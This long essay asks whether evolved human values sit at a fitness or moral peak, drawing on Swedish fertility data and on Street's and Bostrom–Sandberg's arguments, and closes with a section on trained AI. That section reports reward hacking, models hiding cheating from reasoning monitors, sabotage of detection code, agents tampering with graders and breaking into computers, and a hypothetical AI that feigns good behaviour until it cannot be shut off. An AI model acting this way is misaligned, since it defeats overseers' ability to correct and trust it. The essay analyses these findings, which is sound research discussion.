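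Women have 6.1 children on average across 70 populations with little deliberate birth control, compared with 2.6 across 70 populations that practise it. According to *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, many evolutionary demographers have argued that small modern families could still be adaptive if the economic rewards are large enough. Two well-educated, prosperous children might eventually produce more descendants than five poor ones.

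In 1995, Hillard Kaplan and three colleagues published a study of men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Goodman and colleagues list it among several studies in which children from smaller families got more education or wealth, but were no more likely to survive and had no more children of their own. These studies followed only one generation of offspring, so smaller families might still have led to more descendants in later generations.

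Goodman and colleagues traced 13,672 people born at a hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, along with all their registered descendants up to 2009. By then almost all the grandchildren had been born, but many great-grandchildren had not. To allow for this, the researchers estimated how many more children each living descendant would have and multiplied that number by the descendant's relatedness to the original cohort member. Suppose a woman has four grandchildren who are expected to have 0.5 more children each, and two baby great-grandchildren who are expected to have 1.8 each. Her estimated fitness is 4 × ¼ × 0.5 + 2 × ⅛ × 1.8, or 0.95.

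The table compares cohort members whose parents had seven or more children with those whose parents had one or two, after adjusting for social position and circumstances at birth. The differences are in standard deviations, converted where necessary.

| Outcome for the cohort member | Difference if parents had 7 or more children |
|---|---|
| School marks | −0.33 |
| Going to university | −0.96 |
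| Family income | −0.21 |
| Number of children | +0.05 (may be chance) |
| Estimated long-term fitness | +0.12 |

Small families brought the next generation better marks and higher incomes, but this advantage did not lead to more descendants. It was largest in families that already had a high social position, and some of it lasted to the original parents' great-grandchildren.

Data on the cohort members' own families support the same conclusion. Members had 1.7 children on average, and those with more children had more grandchildren and great-grandchildren and higher estimated fitness. The relationship was nearly linear, with no sign of levelling off even in the largest families. Estimated fitness had a correlation of 0.84 with number of children and 0.97 with number of grandchildren.

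This is good evidence that most of these Swedes were not at a local maximum of fitness. It isn't conclusive, because people who had six children may have been healthier or better able to support them, and a couple who stopped at two might not have done as well with six. But the relevant small change is from two children to three, and nothing in the data suggests that a third child would have left them with fewer grandchildren. The result may not hold everywhere, because Sweden's welfare state may have made large families unusually easy to raise and the measure of fitness leaves out help to relatives.

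Descendants of poorer families also had children earlier, but this didn't raise their estimated fitness. Shorter generations helped the fast bacteria in the first section because their numbers were growing, but in a shrinking population, shorter generations make a lineage shrink faster. If women average 1.6 children, each generation is 0.8 times the size of the last. After 150 years, a lineage with 25-year generations falls to 26 per cent of its original size, while one with 30-year generations falls to 33 per cent.

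### Why wealth stopped turning into children

Kaplan and colleagues explain small families by a change in what wealth consists of. Among hunter-gatherers, wealth was mostly food, and a well-fed woman conceived more readily, so extra income led to more children without any planning. Parents also had reason to spend years teaching each child, since foraging takes great skill. Once wealth included money and land, getting richer no longer raised fertility in the same way, because a woman's ovaries respond to how much she eats rather than how much she owns. People are still inclined to invest in skills, and wages now depend heavily on education, so they study longer, start families later and spend more on each child.

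Wealthier people often have more children in small-scale societies, but in populations that depend on markets the association is frequently absent or negative, according to *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries*. Kaplan and colleagues found a good deal of support for their theory in American surveys, but they don't regard the tests as definitive, partly because they did some of the analyses before forming the hypotheses.

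Their theory also implies that many educated people end up with fewer children than they want, because their fertility declines while they wait. These couples fall short both in fitness and by their own standards.

*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* contrasts this theory with one that emphasizes modern contraception, which separated sex from reproduction. Low fertility isn't adaptive under either theory. It's hard to say how much each explains, but people may have started having fewer descendants than they could long before modern contraception. A chapter in the National Research Council's *Offspring* (2003) describes suggestive evidence that men in herding societies marry fewer wives than they can afford, so that each child inherits more animals. If so, these men were already giving up descendants to preserve their family's wealth and standing.

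### Infanticide and the age of family limitation

These findings bear on a dispute about whether people have abandoned what selection gave them. The dispute involves three separate questions: whether people have as many descendants as they could, whether they still want what their ancestors wanted, and whether selection is still changing those wants. The Swedish data are mainly relevant to the first question, while Sotala's argument is about the second.

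Yudkowsky had written that contraception arrived too fast for selection to keep up, which helped break the link between human wants and reproduction. Sotala replied that people never had children just because they wanted sex. A baby dies if nobody looks after it, so our ancestors also needed the desires to have children and to care for them. They weighed these desires against others, such as the desire for their own safety, and sometimes the other desires were stronger. Among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, one field study recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births, or 38 per cent. Women there often had several brief affairs before a lasting marriage, and people often buried the babies of those affairs at birth. The Aché of Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children, and the Tapirapé of Brazil allowed three children per family.

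Sotala thinks the same weighing produces small families among foragers, for whom children are a burden, and larger ones among farmers, for whom they are useful workers. On this view, modern parents resemble foragers. The data on foragers and farmers are mixed. An earlier comparison, discussed by Bentley, Jasienska and Goldberg (1993), found no significant difference in average fertility between foragers, gardeners and farmers. A later one, cited in the National Research Council's chapter, found that a society that depended 10 per cent more on agriculture than a related society had about 0.2 more births per woman.

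Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, objected that infanticide is a terrible substitute for contraception. Pregnancy is dangerous and takes a lot of energy, and a woman who kills a newborn has already taken that risk and spent that energy. He argued that this is why contraception has had such large effects wherever people have adopted it. Sotala replied that he hadn't meant the two were equivalent.

Infanticide shows that limiting families is old, but not that foragers sacrificed fitness to do it. A mother who must carry her children through dangerous country may raise more of them if she carries one at a time. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment* describes !Kung mothers in the Kalahari who carry each child for longer where predators are common, and so conceive the next one later. Killing a newborn could likewise have saved an older sibling. If a forager couple could raise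 three of five children by spacing them widely, but only two by trying to keep all five, limiting the family would raise their fitness. A modern couple who stop at two may be weighing the same concerns, but in Sweden a third child would probably have survived and had children too. So Sotala can be right that the weighing is ancient, even though its effect on fitness has changed.

He also cites a 2022 poll in which 22 per cent of people neither had children nor wanted them. The other 78 per cent had or wanted children, which supports his claim that the desire for children persists. But people usually want a few children, and someone can satisfy that desire completely while leaving far fewer descendants than she could.

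### Sperm donation and other unused options

Gwern's strongest example is sperm donation. Some men have fathered hundreds of children this way, giving up little to do so. A man with two children who fathers 200 more by donating increases his number of offspring by 10,000 per cent. Nearly all men could find this out in minutes, yet very few try it.

Women have neglected similar options. In the comments on *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Ben Pace suggested that a woman intent on fitness could have her eggs removed and pay or persuade other women to bear the children. He guessed that many women could have 50 to 100 children this way. Shoshannah Tekofsky replied that such a woman would face a severe backlash, which might also harm her children's prospects. That objection is fair for a scheme of that size, but it applies less well to a man who discreetly donates sperm at a clinic.

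Sotala answered that sperm banks didn't exist in the ancestral environment, so selection never favoured using them. This explains the behaviour well. Donating sperm satisfies none of the desires on his list, since the donor gets neither a partner nor a child to bring up. Adopting a baby satisfies the desire to care for a child, and many people go to great trouble to do it even though it usually adds nothing to their fitness. But accepting this explanation also means accepting Gwern's point that people who understand how to raise their fitness enormously mostly don't want to.

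The large reproductive gain from donating sperm depends on few men doing it. If every man volunteered, the average donor would gain almost nothing, because each child still has only one father. Today's men are still not at a fitness peak, since a rare man who was eager to donate would have far more children than they do. It is less clear whether they are at a *local* maximum. Signing up at a clinic is a small change in behaviour, but a strong desire for children one will never meet might require a large change in human psychology, which a small mutation may not be able to produce.

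Rob Bensinger proposed a different test in the same comments. A parent who wanted only descendants would be strongly tempted to have many children with poorer prospects if that produced more descendants. The Swedish families faced something like this choice, because children in larger families had lower marks and incomes, but their parents had more descendants. Most of the cohort chose small families. They may not have known about the effect on descendants, but few parents would be pleased to learn that they could have had more great-grandchildren by giving each child less.

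### The argument from human numbers

Another participant in these debates thought all of this missed the main fact, which is that people have multiplied into the billions since the ancestral environment largely ended about 10,000 years ago. He argued that, by any useful measure of genetic fitness, our evolved desires have served our genes very well so far.

Human population growth counts against the idea that new conditions quickly make old desires useless for reproduction, but it is weaker evidence for a peak than it looks. If the population grew from 5 million to 8 billion in 400 generations, it grew by an average of about 1.9 per cent per generation. That requires each woman to have only about 2.04 children who survive and reproduce. A lineage in which women averaged three such children would have grown 58-fold in ten generations. A species can therefore become very numerous while most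 of its members leave far fewer descendants than the most successful ones do.

Population numbers also measure absolute fitness, whereas the fitness reading of the local-maximum claim compares a person with slightly different people in the same conditions. Farming and medicine could have increased the number of people whatever their desires, as long as those desires led them to raise some children. The growth may not last, either. Goodman and colleagues noted in 2012 that more than half the world's people belonged to populations with fewer than the roughly 2.1 births per woman needed to replace themselves.

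### Selection on people today

Low fertility doesn't stop selection, because some people still have more children than others. According to Goodman and colleagues, one of the most consistent findings is that selection favours having a first child earlier, in both sexes and in traditional and modern populations. They also describe a study in which American women who were shorter, or had lower cholesterol or blood pressure, tended to have more children. These are associations between traits and family size, like the selection gradients for salmon and birds. They don't by themselves show that the genes behind the traits are becoming more common, and Goodman and colleagues had no genetic data to check this in their own cohort.

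Selection could also act on the desire for children. Before reliable contraception, a person with a strong sex drive and little interest in children would often have had several anyway. Tekofsky argued that birth control changes this, so that in a few generations everyone alive will be descended from people who wanted children, regardless of their sex drive. The direction of change is plausible, but "a few generations" seems far too short. A trait's average changes each generation by roughly its heritability multiplied by the difference between the average parent (counting each parent once per child) and the average person. If the desire for children has a heritability of 0.2 and that difference is 0.1 standard deviations, the average rises by 0.02 standard deviations per generation. A rise of one standard deviation would take 50 generations, or about 1,250 years.

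The Swedish cohort gives another reason to expect slow change. People whose parents had seven or more children had barely more children than people from the smallest families, so whatever made the parents' families large, whether genes or upbringing, did not pass strongly to the next generation.

It is also not obvious that selection now works against the desires that compete with wanting children. In the same cohort, people with higher-status parents, particularly men, had slightly more children because fewer of them remained childless. If wanting status helps a man find a partner, selection could still favour some desire for status, even though men who want it too much put off having children until it is too late. The best balance between wanting status and wanting children would depend on the cost of schooling, the usual age of marriage and the reliability of birth control, all of which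 can change several times in 50 generations.

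## Philosophical arguments about values with an evolutionary origin

Most of the Swedes who had small families left fewer descendants than they could have, but few of them would call that a mistake, because people do not live by the standard of fitness. It makes more sense to judge evolved values by human wellbeing and ideals, by moral truth if there is any, and by the standards of the people who hold them.

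### The evolutionary optimality challenge

If a drug that improves memory would be good for us, why did our ancestors not evolve better memory? Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, ask this kind of question about every proposed enhancement and call it the evolutionary optimality challenge. They compare evolution to a great engineer whose work an amateur should hesitate to alter, and describe three kinds of answer that would justify going ahead with an enhancement.

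The first is changed trade-offs. The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy. When food was scarce, a brain that used even more energy could have been a serious handicap. Where food is plentiful, burning more calories is only a small disadvantage, so a treatment that gave people more mental energy might benefit them now even though it would have harmed their ancestors.

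Value discordance is a difference between what raises fitness and what is good for a person or for society. People quickly get used to good things and then want more, a tendency psychologists call the hedonic treadmill. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that this restlessness, along with jealousy, anxiety and envy, may have helped our ancestors to reproduce while making them less happy. If so, a treatment that raised people's usual level of happiness could be good for them even if it lowered their fitness. A mediocre mechanic could not design a BMW but could turn one into a crude device for collecting rain. Similarly, the treatment's designer need not be a better engineer than evolution, because the treatment aims at happiness rather than fitness.

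Evolutionary restrictions are limits on what selection could produce, or could produce in the time available. Appendicitis often killed people before surgery existed, so our ancestors would probably have been fitter with no appendix at all. But a smaller appendix is more prone to infection, so selection may have kept it from shrinking away. A surgeon can remove it in one step. Slowness is another restriction. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent takes about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from 0.01 per cent of a population to half of it. (They describe the mutation as recessive, but the figure fits one that works in a single copy. A recessive one would take about ten million generations, because at first almost nobody would have two copies.)

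Their example of the test is a drug that makes people more compassionate. The body could presumably have produced a similar substance, so evolutionary restrictions don't explain why we aren't more compassionate. The likely explanation is that extra compassion would have lowered fitness. A very compassionate person might have spared enemies who later came back, made less convincing threats, and helped people who would never repay her. Those effects would have been bad for her descendants but may well be good for everyone else, so the drug passes the test by value discordance.

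A drug that lets people sleep less is harder to justify. If sleep only saved energy, plentiful food would explain why people might now benefit from less of it. But sleep has other functions that scientists understand poorly, and the drug might interfere with them. Bostrom and Sandberg advise proceeding only with great caution when nobody can explain why a trait is as it is. Other evidence, such as long experience with a drug or tests on animals, may justify trying it, but Bostrom and Sandberg would still watch for subtle side effects. Even a drug that passes their evolutionary test needs clinical trials. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) repeat the warning that attempts to enhance complex evolved systems often fail or backfire.

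The test depends on having the right evolutionary explanation, and the one for compassion is plausible but untested. Bostrom and Sandberg also advise that if we can't see how a value-discordant change would reduce fitness, we should suspect an important effect we have missed. By the gradient argument, this advice applies mainly to large changes. Near a smooth peak, slightly more compassion might lower fitness by one part in ten thousand, a drop too small to notice even for someone who understood the trait well.

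People seem very unlikely to be at a local maximum of wellbeing. Some anxiety protects us from dangers, so less is not always better. But it would be a coincidence if the amounts of anxiety, jealousy and envy that were best for reproduction were also exactly the best for happiness.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Someone could accept all this and still think that evolution gave us a fair grasp of right and wrong. The philosopher Sharon Street argues that this is hard to defend if moral truth is independent of us. Her target in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) is realism about value, the view that some things are good, bad or required regardless of anyone's attitudes, including the attitudes people would have after reflection. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

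1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. Realists must say either that this influence had no relation to the independent truths about value, or that it led people towards them.
3. If it had no relation to them, most of our value judgements are probably mistaken.
4. The claim that selection led people towards these truths is a poor scientific explanation.
5. Realism therefore commits us either to an implausible scepticism or to bad science, and we should give it up.

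To support the first premise, Street points to judgements that people make in nearly every culture, such as that survival is worth pursuing, that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we should repay kindness. Creatures with the opposite values would have left few descendants. In her account, people inherit simple tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, rather than whole moral judgements. Chimpanzees seem to share these tendencies, which selection shaped and which influenced the judgements that people later reached through language and culture. If we had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that killing another man's children was called for, and our considered morality would probably be different too. Street acknowledges that this evolutionary history is speculative and that her argument depends on something like it being true.

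Street illustrates the third premise with a boat. Someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides carry the boat may arrive, but only by luck. A realist might answer that we can steer, because we can reflect on our values and correct them. Street agrees that reflection has changed what people value, but she argues that reflection tests a value judgement against other value judgements. If selection distorted all of them, it also distorted the ones we use for testing.

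The fourth premise concerns two explanations of why certain judgements spread. On the tracking account, our ancestors benefited from perceiving truths about value, much as cheetahs benefited from speed. Street instead proposes the adaptive link account, on which the judgements helped because they connected circumstances to useful responses, as a reflex connects a hot surface to pulling one's hand away. Parents who judged that they should care for their children left more descendants because the judgement led them to do so, and this explanation holds whether or not the judgement was true.

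Street thinks the adaptive link account is simpler and clearer than the tracking account. Noticing a predator helps an animal survive, but it is unclear how noticing an independent moral truth would have kept anyone alive. Her account also covers judgements that many of us now reject, such as the judgement that outsiders deserve worse treatment than members of one's own group. People have a deep tendency to judge this way, and it may have directed help towards relatives and those likely to return it. The tracking account explains judgements by their truth, so it can't explain this one if it is false. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga, 2015) defends the tracking account and argues that the three main objections to it are flawed.

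A realist could also say that our grasp of moral truth is a by-product of some other ability, like our talent for astrophysics. Street replies that such a specialised ability could hardly arise by accident. This reply seems weaker than the rest of her case, since moral thinking may need only general reasoning. But general reasoning has to start from premises about what matters, and her dilemma applies to those premises.

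Pain is perhaps the realist's best example, because it seems bad whatever anyone thinks of it. Street asks what makes a sensation a pain. If a sensation could be a pain even for someone who enjoyed it, he no longer obviously has a reason to stop it. If it is a pain only because he dislikes it, its badness depends on his attitude. Some realists would accept that pain's badness depends on dislike and keep their view, since they care that the badness doesn't depend on our beliefs or judgements.

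Street concludes that truths about value depend on our attitudes. As an illustration, she uses the view that a person's judgement is true if they would still hold it in reflective equilibrium, which they reach by testing their judgements against each other and the facts until they fit together. On this view, evolved values overlap with true ones because the true ones are worked out from the values people start with. But people's present values need not be at a local maximum. For example, a man who despises outsiders is mistaken by this standard if he would stop despising them after reflection.

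### Third-factor replies

In 2010 the philosophers David Enoch and Erik Wielenberg each defended moral realism by arguing that certain values we hold could be correct even if selection did not track moral truth, provided some third factor explains both why we hold them and why they are correct.

Enoch's third factor is the goodness of survival. Selection inclined our ancestors to value what helped them survive and reproduce. If survival is at least somewhat good, many of the things they came to value really were good, even though nobody perceived a moral fact. Wielenberg uses rights as his example. Suppose that any creature with certain mental abilities has rights, and that a creature needs those abilities to believe it has rights. Then everyone who believes they have rights is correct. Evolution explains why we have both the abilities and the belief, and having the abilities guarantees that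 we have rights.

Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept one side of Street's dilemma if a certain normative claim is true and the other side if it is false. Suppose the claim is that pleasure is usually good. If it is true, creatures that evolved to value pleasure are often right. If it is false, many of our values are probably mistaken, and a realist should accept the scepticism that Street finds implausible.

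Critics object that these replies assume what is in question. Enoch starts from the premise that survival is good, but selection would have given us that belief whether or not it was true. Philosophers descended from Street's lion-like people could use the same form of argument. They could start from the premise that it is good for a man to kill his rivals' children, observe that selection made them approve of it, and conclude that their moral sense is reliable. The form of the argument alone therefore can't show which premise is true.

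The usual defence is that nobody can check a basic source of belief without relying on it. We use our eyes to confirm that our eyes work, and we don't regard that as a reason to distrust them. That is fair, but any account of how eyesight evolved has to mention the predators and cliffs our ancestors saw, whereas the adaptive link account explains moral judgements without mentioning moral facts. The third-factor replies show that realism is consistent with evolution, but they give someone who doubts the starting premise no reason to accept it.

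Even if Enoch is right, human values may not be at a local maximum of moral truth. His premise implies that the values selection favoured correlate with the correct ones, but two functions can correlate strongly and peak in different places. Contempt for outsiders, for example, may have helped people survive and still have been wrong, in which case slightly less of it would have been a moral improvement.

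### The fragility of value

Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* can seem to support the opposite view, that human values sit on a narrow peak. He argues that unless goals that inherit human values in detail shape the future, it will contain almost nothing of worth. His best-known example is boredom. A mind with almost all our values except the wish not to repeat itself might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might value the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, without caring whether it had done so. Yudkowsky thinks that losing any one of several such components could ruin the future, though he doesn't claim this of every component.

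The table gives invented scores for futures in which different agents get exactly what they want.

| Who shapes the future | Score by human values | Score by human values without boredom | Score by number of paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| A mind like ours that never gets bored | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| A machine that wants only paperclips | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The fall from 100 to 1 in the first column of scores is the fragility that Yudkowsky describes. But each agent scores highest by its own values, because it has brought about the future it ranks highest. Human values are at a peak in this table for the same reason that the machine's are, so the peak is no evidence that evolution had a goal. Yudkowsky regards human boredom as an accident of evolution. He expects that most possible minds would explore for a while and then repeat the best option they had found. He also holds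 that any standard we could use to call a change in human values an improvement exists only in human brains.

Being at a peak doesn't explain why value falls so steeply, since small departures from a smooth peak reduce value very little. Suppose a mind divides 100 hours between discovery and comfort, and we score the result as hours of discovery × hours of comfort. The best split, 50 hours of each, scores 2,500. A mind that cares slightly more about discovery might choose 55 and 45 and score 2,475, a loss of only 1 per cent. A mind that cares nothing for discovery spends all 100 hours on comfort and scores zero. In this example, getting the weights slightly wrong does little harm, but leaving out one value destroys the whole score, even if the list of remaining values looks almost the same.

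It also matters how thoroughly the mind pursues its goals. Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. A less thorough mind might have left some hours for discovery out of habit. One participant in a discussion of the essay *On the fragility of values* pointed out that the modern world produces a lot of carbon dioxide although nobody is trying to maximise it. Things we value could likewise be side effects of other goals. The essay itself concludes that values are fairly robust once fully specified, and that the danger lies in defining them. A mind that cared about everything we care about, and also about something else, could still produce a good world.

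Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, doubts that a small error would do so much harm, and the fragility of value is among the topics of her interview in Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*. She has compared values to faces, which are also complicated. A written description of a face that left out the nose would allow some horrible results, yet programs that learn from photographs can generate convincing faces without anyone writing a description. She also argues that if people can still correct an AI system, what matters is whether they correct its mistakes faster than its influence grows. The comparison with faces shows that machines can learn a complicated target from examples, but not that what they learn would remain accurate under extreme optimisation, because a program that generates typical faces is not searching for the most extreme face that fits its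 criteria.

### Whether people rank their own values highest

The people in the table of futures got everything they valued. Real people have conflicting values and pursue them imperfectly, so someone slightly different from a given person might do better by that person's standards than the person does.

We have some reason to expect people to defend their values. Suppose someone offers a mother a pill that would make her happier but stop her loving her son. She would almost certainly refuse, because she judges the pill by her present values, which include how her son's life goes. But she might gladly take a pill that cured her of jealousy, because neither her son's life nor anything else she cares about depends on her jealousy.

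People do try to weaken some of their desires. Bostrom and Sandberg list diet pills, weight-loss clubs and hypnotherapy among the ways to control a craving for fat and sugar. This is weaker evidence than it looks that people are not at a local maximum, since many dieters object only to the craving's effects. If cake were harmless, they might be glad to keep wanting it. Prejudice is a better test, because someone who notices that she trusts strangers less when they have a foreign accent may wish she didn't, even if it never affects how she treats them. She objects to the attitude itself, so by her own standards she is not at a local maximum.

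Testing this is harder when the standard also changes. Suppose a jealous husband scores three versions of himself, first by his present standards and then by those he would have after a year of reflection. The numbers are again invented.

| Version of him | By his present standards | By his standards after reflection |
|---|---|---|
| As jealous as now | 6 | 3 |
| Less jealous | 8 | 6 |
| Not jealous at all | 5 | 9 |

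A man would like to be less jealous, but he believes that a man with no jealousy can't really be in love. A year later he no longer believes this and would rather have no jealousy at all. His present character is not at a peak by either standard, and the change he prefers now differs from the one he would choose later.

A person's later standards aren't necessarily better than his earlier ones, because not every change of standards comes from thinking. A soldier who grows callous may also come to see callousness as strength, and he will then be content with what he has become. His approval doesn't show that he has improved, since the change removed the attitudes that would have led him to object to it. To distinguish this kind of change from one that comes from thinking, we have to look at how the standards changed, for example whether the person learned something true or found a conflict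 between two of his beliefs.

A person in reflective equilibrium would have no such conflicts left, and might be at a local maximum by standards she had no reason to revise. Few people, if any, have reached that state, and two people who started with different values might reach different equilibria. Natural selection would not have brought them there, because a desire could spread whether or not the people who had it were glad to have it.

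## Evidence from trained AI systems and AI lineages under selection

An AI developer can choose a measure and train a system on it, whereas nobody chooses what natural selection favours. One might therefore expect the system's goal to match the measure, even though few people want to maximise their fitness. AI researchers have argued for years about whether human evolution is a reason to doubt that expectation, and experiments on trained systems now provide more direct evidence. A separate dispute concerns populations of AI systems in which some spread while others disappear.

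### The argument from human evolution

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) sets out the general argument. Training adjusts a neural network's settings until its behaviour scores well on a specified objective. The finished network may itself plan, comparing possible actions by an internal standard. Since the score depends only on behaviour, training can leave in place any internal standard that leads to high-scoring behaviour in the training environment. The paper uses human evolution as its example, because selection for fitness produced people who plan very skilfully, but mostly for ends other than fitness.

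In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) expects that as an AI system's abilities grow, they will carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does. He calls the point at which this happens the "sharp left turn". He draws a comparison with human intelligence, which evolved among foragers and later worked for building rockets, but didn't make people any keener to maximise their descendants. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that someone who knew only that selection had favoured getting enough energy from food would hardly have predicted that people would invent sucralose, a sweetener with practically no calories. They think it is just as hard to predict what an AI will want after its developers have trained it to be helpful.

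Sotala agrees that a want that spread because of its effects in one environment is not guaranteed to have the same effects in another, and that this applies to AI systems as well as people. But he rejects the conclusion that a trained system will probably pursue something unrecognisably different from its developer's aim. What natural selection favours can change, as it did when it favoured pale moths and then dark ones, whereas a developer who trains a program to label pictures rewards correct labels throughout. Sotala therefore thinks the better human parallel is the desire to look after one's children, which most people still have despite enormous changes in how they live. An AI trained only to respect human values, without competing wants, might keep to its aim even more reliably than people do.

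In leogao's view, the argument doesn't require selection to have a constant target, only drives that leave an agent to work out what to do and a new environment where acting on them has different results. leogao imagines an AI that has wanted to make tiny metal squiggles since its training. It keeps people happy while they can switch it off, so that it can survive to make squiggles, and stops once they can't. Its drive never changed, so the durability of human drives is no reason to expect such an AI to keep behaving well. A constant target prevents a system's aims from going wrong because the target moved, but it doesn't help if two different aims earn the same score on every training example.

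### Pope's objection to the comparison

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues that evolution and AI training work too differently for anyone to learn much from comparing them. Selection changes a species' genes slightly in each generation. Each animal also learns during its lifetime, but nearly all of that learning is lost when it dies. Pope estimates that a human brain that updates twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. Human abilities therefore grew rapidly once people could pass on what they had learned. AI developers put most of their computing power into a single large training run, rather than repeatedly running billions of learning steps, deleting the learner and making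 one small change to the design. Pope therefore sees no comparable body of lost learning that an AI could suddenly start retaining.

Pope treats values in the same way. A woman born today has been learning in a modern world all her life, so she is not an ancestral woman in new surroundings. On his account, ancestral and modern people come from two training runs on different data, and their differences therefore don't show how one trained system behaves when its surroundings change. Selection also never corrects what a person is learning during her lifetime, whereas a developer who notices a mistake can change the data or the reward.

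Pope's case seems strong for the speed of progress but weaker for values. A child raised among ice-cream shops learns to want ice cream because she inherits reward circuitry that selection shaped in a different environment. One commentator suggested comparing evolution with the whole field of AI research, and a single training run with a person's lifetime of learning. That comparison leaves two gaps, because people don't exactly value either fitness or what would maximise their brains' rewards. Another participant replied that developers' feedback is far denser than selection's, so both gaps should be smaller in AI. The two disagreed about how much denser it is. The first compared the 50 years it takes to count someone's grandchildren with about five months for a large training run, while the second counted the thousands of years that selection needs to produce a noticeable trait.

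### A coin at the end of every level

In Pope's view, humans are not an example of a finished system meeting a new environment, but experimenters can create that case. In the simple video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps through computer-generated levels to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward in training had come from the coin, but reaching the end had earned the same reward because the coin was always there.

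This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for an unintended goal. Langosco and colleagues also found it in mazes. Agents that had always found a piece of cheese in the top right-hand corner during training still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In another maze, agents earned a reward for opening chests, each of which used up one key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so picking up every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents kept collecting keys they had no use for. This closely parallels the sugar example, because keys were scarce in training and plentiful in testing.

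These results favour Hubinger and leogao over Sotala, since the target stayed constant and the agents still learned something else. They also give some support to Pope. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places in some of the training levels, agents became less likely to run past it, and natural selection can't deliberately add such levels. But a developer can remove a misleading correlation from the training levels only after noticing it. The agents were also small networks that couldn't understand an instruction to fetch the coin. Today's language models can understand such an instruction, so if they do something else, it is less likely to be because they didn't know what was asked.

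### Whether models pursue the task, the tests or the score

A developer who trains a language model to write software usually runs automatic tests on its code and rewards the model when the code passes. The model could end up pursuing working software, passed tests or a high score. The table shows how these aims would differ in their pure forms.

| Situation | Working software | Passing tests | High score |
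|---|---|---|---|
| Tests are sound and secure | Writes working code | Writes working code | Writes working code |
| Tests miss a serious bug | Fixes the bug | Leaves the bug | Leaves the bug |
| The file that records the score is open to editing | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone | Edits the file |

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of research tasks in which it could see the code that scored it. On a broader set of tasks, it cheated in 8 of 1,087 attempts. When METR asked o3 ten times whether the user wanted this kind of cheating, it answered no every time. So the cheating wasn't a misunderstanding, which counts against the idea that a constant target reliably produces a model devoted to the task. But o3 doesn't fit the right-hand column neatly either,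 because most of its attempts were honest even when it could see the scoring code.

A developer might respond by penalising models for planning to cheat. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) that penalised such plans when they appeared in models' written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but stopped revealing it in that reasoning. This result supports Hubinger's view and weakens Pope's point that developers can correct what they notice, since a correction may remove only the signs of misbehaviour.

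MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied how learning to cheat affects a model's other behaviour. They gave a model documents describing ways to fool coding tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned the tricks and, in 12 per cent of trials on a separate task, also tried to sabotage code meant to help detect such cheating, although training had not rewarded sabotage. When the training instructions described the tricks as acceptable, the model used them just as much, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Two models can therefore earn the same reward for the same actions and develop different dispositions, as Hubinger argued. But the experiment also supports Pope, because changing the instructions is a remedy available to developers but not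 to natural selection.

The closest match to the right-hand column comes from an OpenAI evaluation in 2026. According to Lo and Zhao, roughly 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort on understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 helped break into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were all in the same evaluation, so this is closer to one observation than to 700. They may have cared about the score itself, or have learned in training that a useful first step in any task is finding out how it is graded.

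The comparison with human evolution unexpectedly fails because some AI systems pursue something close to the measure that shaped them. Hardly any humans pursue fitness, even when they have an easy opportunity like sperm donation. The AI systems' behavior is a problem for their developers, who used the measure only as a stand-in for useful work.

### What longer training would favour

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, sorts the models that training might produce into four kinds. A "training saint" pursues the goal that the developer specified. A misgeneralised model pursues a different goal that happened to score well, such as reaching the end of a game level. A reward-seeker wants a high score on the current task. A schemer performs well to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. All four can behave identically in training, so one can ask which of them very long selection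 would favour.

If all four earn the same reward, more training doesn't favor any of them. Their differences are like the taste for music, which affected a value set but not fitness, so something other than the reward determines which kind appears. Carlsmith worries about this because a great many goals would give a model a reason to scheme, while the goals that lead to good performance without scheming are much more specific. He also expects careless human feedback to reward models that only seem well-intentioned.

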